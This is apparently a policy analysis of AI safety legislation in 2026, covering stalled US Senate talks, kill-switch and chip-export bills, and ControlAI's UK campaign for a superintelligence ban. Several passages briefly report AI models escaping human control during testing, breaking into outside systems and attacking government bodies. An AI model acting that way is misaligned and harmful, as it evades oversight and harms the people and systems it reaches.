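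If Congress does not pass the bill before January 3, Trahan and Obernolte will have to reintroduce it. By then, seven months will have passed since the June draft, long enough for METR's time horizon to more than triple at its recent growth rate. Some groups that rejected the draft also came to think the delay was harmful. By August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI had argued in Fortune (2026) that Congress needed a federal framework immediately because developers lacked clear legal duties.

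Waiting seems to have done little harm so far, because Leicht is probably right that the June draft would have failed anyway. The harm will be greater if the new Congress offers a deal that could pass and the coalition built to defeat the moratorium refuses it too. Carson said in 2025 that there was room to debate preempting a limited set of state laws while passing a federal one. Trahan's November terms are close to what Carson described, so how ARI and its allies respond will show whether they were bargaining or opposed to preemption in any form.

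### Chip controls by the same route

In late 2026, supporters of stricter rules on AI chips wanted to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, a must-pass bill. The AI Overwatch Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks champions, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling their most powerful AI chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the Match Act targets exports of chipmaking machines.

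Banks had tried this route in 2025, when the Senate's version of the defence bill included his GAIN AI Act. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped it in December, as they did preemption.

This time the supporters got every approval they needed. House and Senate leaders agreed to include the three bills, which left only Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, to approve them. He did so on December 3 (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). If he had refused, the provisions would probably have failed without a vote.

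Opponents of the chip controls used an argument familiar from the preemption fight. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a former Republican congressman asked Congress to keep the controls out of the defence bill and avoid harming the industry. Few defence bills are clean in the sense of leaving out unrelated measures. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains an act on forests and another on water projects.

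The chip bills had advantages that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Export controls fit in a defence bill, and members of both parties who worry about China support them whatever they think about AI safety. Safety advocates who favour the controls therefore rely on allies with a different goal, as they did against the moratorium.

AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the House text included all three bills as of December 8, and that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days. Neither chamber had held its final vote. If the president signs the bill this month, the ban on selling the most powerful chips could expire as early as mid-2028, and its supporters would need another bill to extend it.

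## The US Senate in autumn 2026 and laws passed after crises

A measure can get through Congress quickly as part of a must-pass bill or after a crisis. After a terrorist attack or a bank failure, members have passed a law within weeks on a subject they had ignored for years. Some advocates conclude that AI legislation will also pass after a crisis, and that their job until then is to have a good draft ready.

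Events in September 2026 partly tested that idea. AI incidents had alarmed members of both parties, several draft bills already existed, and the Senate majority leader was helping to write another. Congress passed none of them before the election.

### Three laws that passed quickly

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 widened the government's powers to wiretap, search and track money. The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) of 2008 let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to rescue banks. A 2022 law requires companies in critical industries, such as energy and health care, to report serious cyberattacks to the government.

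| | PATRIOT Act | TARP | Cyber incident reporting act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Terrorist attacks, September 11, 2001 | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | Colonial Pipeline attack, May 7, 2021 |
| Signed | October 26, 2001 | October 3, 2008 | March 15, 2022 |
| Time from crisis to signature | 45 days | 18 days | 10 months |
| What existed before the crisis | Earlier Justice Department requests and stalled money-laundering bills | A Treasury memo on rescuing banks | A commission's recommendation |

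The attorney general, John Ashcroft, sent Congress a draft of the PATRIOT Act about a week after the attacks. His department could work that fast because it had sought many of the same powers in earlier years without getting them. The House passed the final text the day after it was introduced, and the Senate passed it 98 to 1. Congress set many of the surveillance powers to expire after four years, then made most of them permanent.

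In April 2008, five months before Lehman Brothers failed, two Treasury officials wrote a plan for a bank rescue in a memo known as "Break the Glass". The proposal the Treasury sent to Congress in September was three pages long. Members expanded it, but the House voted it down, 228 to 205. Share prices fell about 7% that day. Two days later the Senate attached the rescue to an unrelated bill and passed it, and the House followed on October 3. Within weeks the Treasury was buying shares in banks instead of the bad mortgage assets it had told Congress it would buy. The law gave it enough discretion to switch without asking Congress again.

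The cyber law took longer. In 2020, a commission set up by Congress recommended requiring companies to report cyberattacks. A year later, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast, to shut down for several days. Senators introduced a bill that September, but negotiators left it out of the December defence bill. It passed as part of a government spending bill about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and revived fears of cyberattacks. Companies still did not have to report anything until an agency wrote the rules, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them.

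In all three cases, somebody had worked out the main idea before the crisis, which supports pre-positioning. But the people who had done this work were already inside government. Ashcroft's department and the Treasury could send Congress a bill as the official response to the emergency, which no outside group can do. Also, no president tried to stop any of the three laws.

### Crises that led to no law

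These examples also make crises look more productive than they are, because I-know-it-passed is the reason anyone remembers them.

 A fair test would start from a list of crises and count how many produced a law.

Some grave crises did not lead to major federal laws. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a Senate proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, and Congress did not pass a national data breach law in response.

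Congress passed a gun safety law in June 2022, a month after the school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, and nine and a half years after the one at Sandy Hook. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists it among the large bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol, together with $1.2 trillion for infrastructure and $280 billion for semiconductors and research. He argues that the parties cooperate most often during crises. But the link is loose, since neither the pandemic nor the Capitol attack had much to do with guns or infrastructure.

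### Early September: alarm and a draft

By late summer 2026 Congress had many AI bills to consider. One was the FRONTIER Act. Another, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a federal programme to test advanced AI. Ted Lieu had said in 2024 that a law would need to name the harm it was meant to stop. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test, he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Lieu's website, explains that the bill would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to act.

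Outside groups had drafts too. ARI (2026) published a blueprint for federal law in August and noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published one. By contrast, in spring 2023, by Green-Lowe's account, the safety movement had no bill to offer a frightened Congress.

Over the summer, AI models repeatedly escaped human control during testing and broke into outside computer systems. On September 4 the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called this behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote to the AI companies, not Congress, and asked them to jointly slow development until safety research caught up.

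The following week a resignation at Anthropic added to the alarm, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was already negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce a bill as early as the next week.

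*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Reuters had learned about the draft bill from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would have placed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

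The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), one option was to let the commerce secretary ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That is a much weaker power than blocking a release, so the draft could still have become a strict law or a mild one.

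Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and publicly raised concerns on September 9. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, wrote that the bill faced difficulties but was still the most likely route to a law that year.

### The week of September 14

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected the idea of a law before the senators had a text to show them. On September 14, Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had great power over AI companies. The next day, Johnson said that companies could police themselves. He also signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, which would last until after the election.

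Trump had a point about his administration's existing power. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly using unspecified criteria to stop the release of frontier models. Hawley thought it was already doing some informal testing, and wanted a law to make sure this continued. Republicans who trusted Trump to handle the problem had less reason to vote for such a law.

That Tuesday, Thune told reporters he thought the Klobuchar bill was the right approach but was unsure whether it would get any traction. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote, citing other priorities and a lack of time. Both remarks come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which also reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Even Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who disputed the word "hoax",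 wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

That week, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill, under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. They argued that the summer's incidents had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" controlled by companies, not the government. A single objection could block it. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that this was probably the only AI measure the Senate could pass soon. He said a larger bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and likely in the lame-duck session too. The House was about to leave Washington, and Kennedy's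 bill did not become law in autumn 2026.

On the same Wednesday, September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals sent a letter to the Senate's leaders, which ARI (2026) published. The signers included ARI, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and Public Citizen, along with the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Consumer Reports. Alex Bores, the co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. They made three demands:

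- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

The signers called these demands the minimum they would expect from a federal framework. They acknowledged that companies had made progress through voluntary agreements, including one that same month, but thought transparency would be inadequate without binding rules.

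After Johnson had already given his answer, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, both Democrats, led House members of both parties in asking their leaders to act immediately. Trahan's office announced the appeal in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

### The stall

By September 29, 19 days after the report that senators might introduce the bill within a week, the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the two parties still did not agree on the bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

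Cruz also blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board. He had cancelled an earlier AI markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. So he was both one of the bill's three main negotiators and one of the people with the most power to hold up alternatives to it.

### What was missing

Barrasso's explanation, a shortage of floor time, is not very convincing. Thune largely controls the Senate's schedule and could have made room for a bill he had helped to negotiate. Leaders can also find time in September of an election year for something they think they must do. In 2008, Congress passed the bank rescue in early October, a month before a presidential election.

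The immediate problem was that the negotiators never published a text, which Cruz blamed on a lack of agreement. Pre-positioning had produced many other drafts but no way to choose between them, and each had its own sponsors and its own answers to the main questions. Lieu's kill switch bill let the government order a shutdown, while Kennedy's left the switch with the company. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run the tests, while the FRONTIER Act gave the main role to the Commerce Department.

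State laws were probably the hardest point to settle. The draft would have overridden them, and the coalition's letter opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Cantwell also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Republicans could not reach 60 votes without Democrats, so they needed either a stronger federal standard or a weaker preemption clause. Either change would have lost them industry support. Public accounts don't show which disagreement ended the talks, and the dispute over who should test the models may have mattered as much.

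Even agreement in the Senate would not have been enough, because the Speaker did not want a law and the president had ridiculed the case for one. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had attention and there were proposals, but too few of the politicians who controlled the outcome were willing to act. That is the largest difference from 2001 and 2008, when the administration was asking Congress to hurry.

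### Should advocates wait for a warning shot?

September's events bear on an argument among advocates about how to use an AI incident. Gabs Sherman has argued for pre-positioning. Holly Elmore, of the protest group PauseAI US, replied that incidents help only a movement that is already at work.

Sherman and Elmore agree that doing nothing until an incident would be a mistake, but they differ on what to do in the meantime. Somebody who follows Sherman can spend quiet years on drafts and meetings with officials. Elmore's approach requires recruiting members and making public demands during those years, knowing that most of the demands will fail. This work has to come before an incident because people who have never heard the argument for regulating AI may see an escaped model as an ordinary software fault, or as a reason to give the company better security staff.

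Both kinds of preparation were in place in September 2026. Hawley, Blumenthal and Lieu had bills they could promote within days of the employees' warnings, and twenty organisations could agree on a letter. Neither was enough, which counts against any strong version of either view, and especially against the idea that advocates mainly lack a good draft.

Supporters of waiting could answer that the shock was too small. The summer's incidents killed nobody, whereas the PATRIOT Act followed thousands of deaths and TARP followed the near-collapse of the banking system. That may be right, but it makes waiting a worse plan, because if Congress acts only after a disaster on that scale, advocates who rely on one are accepting the harm they set out to prevent. Leicht also worries about sudden jumps in capability, which may mean that no medium-sized disaster comes between a harmless escape and a catastrophe.

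The incidents may also have taken effect more slowly than the theory of warning shots suggests. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills. Still, members who had ignored the subject in September had a reason to take it up in November.

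Jess Whittlestone, a British AI policy researcher, has written about what advocates can do while governments are uninterested. The crisis laws show why such work can matter. The Treasury's bank memo and the cyber commission's recommendation both came before most politicians took an interest. According to Roll Call, the Thune–Klobuchar bill also built on earlier work, a measure that the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress. It went no further then, and the effort looked wasted.

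Such work needs several years of funding. CAIP had closed more than a year before the moment it had prepared for, while the groups that signed the September letter were still operating. This is a modest argument for steady funding, whichever kind of preparation an advocate prefers.

### Leicht's forecast

Early in 2026 Leicht forecast that Congress would be deadlocked on AI until the midterm elections, and that a brief opening for legislation would follow. Forecasts of policy windows are unusual, and this one avoids the complaint that people recognise windows only after a law has passed.

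He was right about the deadlock. Congress passed no general AI safety law before the election, even though the alarm in September was greater than he could have counted on. He deserves limited credit for this, because Congress rarely passes large, disputed bills shortly before an election, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have made the same guess.

The forecast of an opening looks good so far but is unproven. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, Trahan revised her bill, and senators began to compete over plans for AI. The lame-duck session may also produce a law on chip exports through the defence bill, but chip controls have their own supporters and put no safety duties on American developers. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches that were still in committee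 in December.

Nobody can yet say whether the opening will be brief. If sponsors introduced a popular bill in January 2027 and it took six to nine months, Green-Lowe's minimum, it would pass between July and October. By then the 2028 presidential campaign would be starting to take up some of members' attention.

### Plans for the Congress of January 2027

Even with the new Democratic majorities, the filibuster and the presidential veto remain the main obstacles to a safety law. In a letter of November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). That would leave it four votes short of ending a filibuster and, if all 100 senators voted, 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A safety law therefore needs some Republican votes to pass, and either Trump's signature or many more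 Republican votes to override his veto.

Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to ask for a plan they could begin on the first day. He wanted outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological risks, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

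Van Hollen replied within days. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), he promised to move existing bipartisan bills, set up a joint House-Senate committee and give current committees a larger oversight role. His priorities included mandatory independent evaluation and making developers liable for harm. A leadership race gave senators who cared about AI some bargaining power they had lacked in September, when the majority leader's bill was the only one with a realistic chance of passing.

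If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the kill switch bills by January 3, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the bills will compete for attention with other proposals such as the SAFE AI Act. Reintroducing a bill takes little time, but the new committee chairs can choose which bills to take up.

Several members of Congress want a new committee instead of, or as well as, a new law. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on September 29, the day the stall became public (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper suggested the same in November, while the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to get guardrails in place quickly. Lieu had privately proposed a select committee for the House.

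A select committee is a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject, and it often has the power to investigate but not to send bills to the floor. It could give members expertise and keep AI in the news, but it could also use up the months in which a law might pass. Hickok and Rotenberg point to Schumer's earlier attempt in 2023, when he arranged off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. They objected to the secrecy at the time. The meetings led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but no comprehensive law.

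Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a stronger body, a joint committee on AI safety (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1977. The atomic energy committee could write bills as well as hold hearings, so it could act faster than several committees sharing the subject. It also became a warning about concentrated power, and Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear energy as a leading example of a policy monopoly.

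House members have started with something smaller. On November 19, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), a release from Whitesides's office, describes it as the first caucus to focus on the subject. A caucus is an informal group with no power over bills. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, and that it plans to promote bipartisan bills and have developers and independent experts brief members after an AI security incident. If it works, it could shorten the time between an incident and an agreed response, one of the things Congress lacked in September.

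Whitesides wants targeted rules and says that doing nothing or banning AI is a false choice. Other members are asking for much more. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. On December 6 Slotkin called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China.

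A pause faces every obstacle that stopped the milder Senate draft, and others of its own. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide federal pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would be open to a verifiable, truly global pause that included China, but thought one unlikely. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubted that Congress would regulate the industry at all, because AI companies help write the rules and fund politicians' campaigns.

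## ControlAI's campaign for a ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, wants the same ban and has spent about two years asking legislators to support it, mostly in the United Kingdom. The campaign is unlikely to succeed, since no country had a law on superintelligence in October 2026 and ControlAI also wants an international agreement. But it breaks the goal into small steps it can count, such as meetings, signatures and amendments.

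ControlAI recruited supporters before writing its bill, and one of them later introduced it. CAIP wrote its bill first and then could not find a sponsor.

### From cold emails to signatures

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes asking as many legislators as possible for a meeting. At these meetings, usually two staff members explained why leading AI researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asked the legislator to sign a public statement. ControlAI asked for specific policies later.

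The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The statement does not ask for a ban, but ControlAI argued for one more directly once legislators knew the subject better.

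Staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". When the campaign started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, according to a 2026 comparison of British campaigns by lgonza and a co-author.

ControlAI had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost evenly between the House of Lords and the House of Commons, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Roughly three employees did this work full time.

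Of the legislators who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% later signed. If ControlAI had briefed one such legislator at each of 160 meetings, that rate would have produced about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the signatures probably did not result from these briefings. Emails from constituents account for few of the rest. lgonza attributes between 5 and 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 emails sent by ControlAI's British subscribers, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

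Colleagues probably mattered more. García Martínez writes that once 40 or 50 legislators had signed, they began introducing others to the campaign, and support spread faster and faster. ControlAI had counted on this, and wanted legislators to know that their colleagues also knew about the danger, so that speaking up would feel less risky.

The published totals do not show a lasting acceleration, however. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around the end of 2025, about a year after it began systematic briefings, and then took until May to add another 25, so the rate fell from about eight a month to five or six. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced ControlAI's bill in September, still put the coalition at "over 125" when he argued for the bill. The most receptive legislators may have signed first, or staff may have moved from collecting signatures to working on policy.

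ControlAI has tried the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. By March 2026 the organisation had briefed 279 legislators across all countries, according to Andrea Miotti (2026).

### A comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was fast, lgonza and the co-author compared it with eight British campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting. For each campaign, they recorded how many people it recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. The comparison is not independent, because both writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft. The writers disclosed all this.

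Four of the eight campaigns asked national legislators to back a specific position or sign something. Dividing their recruits by the time they took gives these yearly rates:

| Campaign | What legislators did | Recruits | Time | Recruits per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
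| ControlAI | Signed the statement on extinction risk | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net-zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | Up to 2, informally |

The other four recruited local councillors or voters, or built memberships over decades. The comparison concluded that ControlAI was the fastest or close to it, and had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

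The ranking depends on what one counts. The People's Pledge figure includes only MPs, and ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, well under half the Pledge's rate. The start date also matters, because the comparison begins in December 2024 but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Starting then would lower ControlAI's rate from 94 legislators a year to 75. Zero Hour also recruited about as many legislators per member of staff as ControlAI did.

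ControlAI had the least familiar cause. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge started when polls showed 61% of the public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. ControlAI had no similar help, so its speed is still impressive.

The comparison cannot show how often signatures lead to a law, because it includes only well-known and relatively successful campaigns. Even among these, signatures were a poor guide to results. Zero Hour won the support of 192 MPs, about four times as many as ControlAI, but the comparison lists no law resulting from its campaign. The Big Ask got the law it wanted, the Climate Change Act of 2008, three and a half years after it began. By then, about 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition.

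Most of ControlAI's supporters also had little control over what Parliament passes. AI companies and their allies had far more access to the ministers who do control it. In the comparison, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with these companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers meet companies for many reasons, so not every meeting was an attempt to stop regulation. Still, a hundred backbenchers and peers can raise a subject repeatedly without getting a bill onto the government's timetable.

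### Two debates, an amendment and a bill

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, secured the first and feared there might be only five years to act (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026)). In the second, on an international moratorium, a speaker argued that a country can set a standard before a technology arrives. The speaker's example was the committee under Baroness Warnock, which proposed limits on experiments with human embryos before scientists could reach those limits (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026)).

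Neither debate could change the law, and ministers were unconvinced. Between the two debates, the government told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could build it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

On March 18, Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. ControlAI advised on the text, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

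This was a good bill to amend, because attaching a provision to a government bill is the closest British equivalent to attaching one to a must-pass bill in Congress. But the government has the votes to reject an amendment it dislikes. In late November it promised to pass the cyber bill and to add its own amendment on whether the new rules should cover government services. It did not mention a power to shut down AI in that announcement.

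ControlAI's most ambitious request was a complete ban, and it drafted a bill for one with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's motion to introduce the bill on September 8, 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law.

The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK, and would give the government powers to monitor and restrict earlier steps towards it. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill defines the banned systems as those that could seriously damage national security by displacing or getting around human authorities. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

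Sobel's bill was a private member's bill (one introduced by an ordinary member), so it was very unlikely to become law. A few such bills have made major changes, such as the 1967 act that legalised abortion in Great Britain, but the government gave that bill extra debating time, which Sobel's did not get. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security.

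Campaigners often use such bills to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that the bill's next debate, its second reading, was due on November 13. The bill had not become law by December.

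Support shrank as the request grew stronger, from 125 signatures on a general statement to just over 70 for a ban. The two groups are partly different, since the larger figure includes the devolved legislatures. Still, 70 British legislators publicly supporting a ban is a real change from 2024, when ControlAI had no supporters.

### Britain's answer

The government gave several reasons for not legislating. On September 28, Lord Wood of Anfield told Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter to Burnham, in answer to a question, that existing regulators should govern most AI where people use it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that copyright law already made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in Britain. The lawyer John Buyers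 told Tech Policy Press, a news site, that Narayan had overstated the law. A developer that copies protected material risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from breaking a ban.

Burnham set out a broader position on November 30, in front of the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that the technology might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

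- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a ban on superintelligence. A dedicated British law would also have to wait for progress abroad (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). That could take a long time, because the G20 works by consensus and President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. If ministers wait for the Compact, a domestic bill may not appear until late 2027 or 2028.

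ControlAI advised on the amendment and wrote the ban bill, so its influence on both is easy to trace. Its influence on Burnham is much harder to establish. The September 11 letter asked him to use the G20 presidency for an AI agreement, and later that month he told the UN he would, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* describes. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office by May, but the staff it met may have been his predecessor's.

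Many other people and events could have influenced Burnham. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic over safety, and AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. The November 30 announcement mentions conversations with AI company leaders and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, but not ControlAI. The institute had written to Burnham the day before, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models.

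Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made another claim to influence in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He wrote that the committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days earlier, had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. The report lists ten gaps in British rules, including independent checks and incident reports, which both appear in the Compact. The Compact is closer to the committee's agenda than to a ban.

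ControlAI probably helped make superintelligence a respectable subject in Parliament before the incidents of 2026, which may have made Burnham's speech easier to give. But there is no public evidence that he would have acted differently without the campaign.

### Does belief have to come first?

ControlAI's strategy is based on the idea that politicians will do little about the danger of superintelligence until they believe in it. Miotti argues that unless leaders deeply understand the risk, their countries will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, or keep up the effort when circumstances change.

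Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). His organisation does this kind of advocacy, and he warns readers to discount his views accordingly. He sorts policymakers into four levels:

- **Level 0:** aware that serious people see a big problem
- **Level 1:** convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe
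- **Level 2:** actively pushing for safety
- **Level 3:** pushing for safety even when it is costly or isolating

Segerie counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) by mid-2026. In a later comment, he gave the number as 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. He rated such statements Level 0 or 1 and thought only about three members had reached Level 3. Many officials he met at international forums had not even reached Level 0.

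Segerie writes that the count has doubled every 5.5 months since early 2023, when it was "a handful". These figures are inconsistent. If "a handful" means four members, growth to 40 takes just over three doublings, or about one a year over that period. Doubling every 5.5 months would have produced more than 500. Congressional interest has clearly grown, but the faster rate is not a sound basis for predicting when a majority will be convinced.

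Estimates of awareness also depend on the words a researcher searches for. Segerie found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI. A reader searched for the idea instead and found 108 submissions, or 7%, that raised loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie replied that fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a comparable disaster. Many organisations therefore seem to worry about loss of control without discussing extinction, the outcome that worries ControlAI most.

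He doubts that a single meeting can change this, and cites research by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who randomly assign voters to different doorstep conversations and later compare their attitudes. Segerie reports a very small effect of about 0.08 standard deviations. The same figure appears in Kalla and Broockman's 2020 study of 6,869 American voters' attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In one of its experiments, arguments alone had no effect. Attitudes changed only when canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judgement, and the change lasted at least four months.

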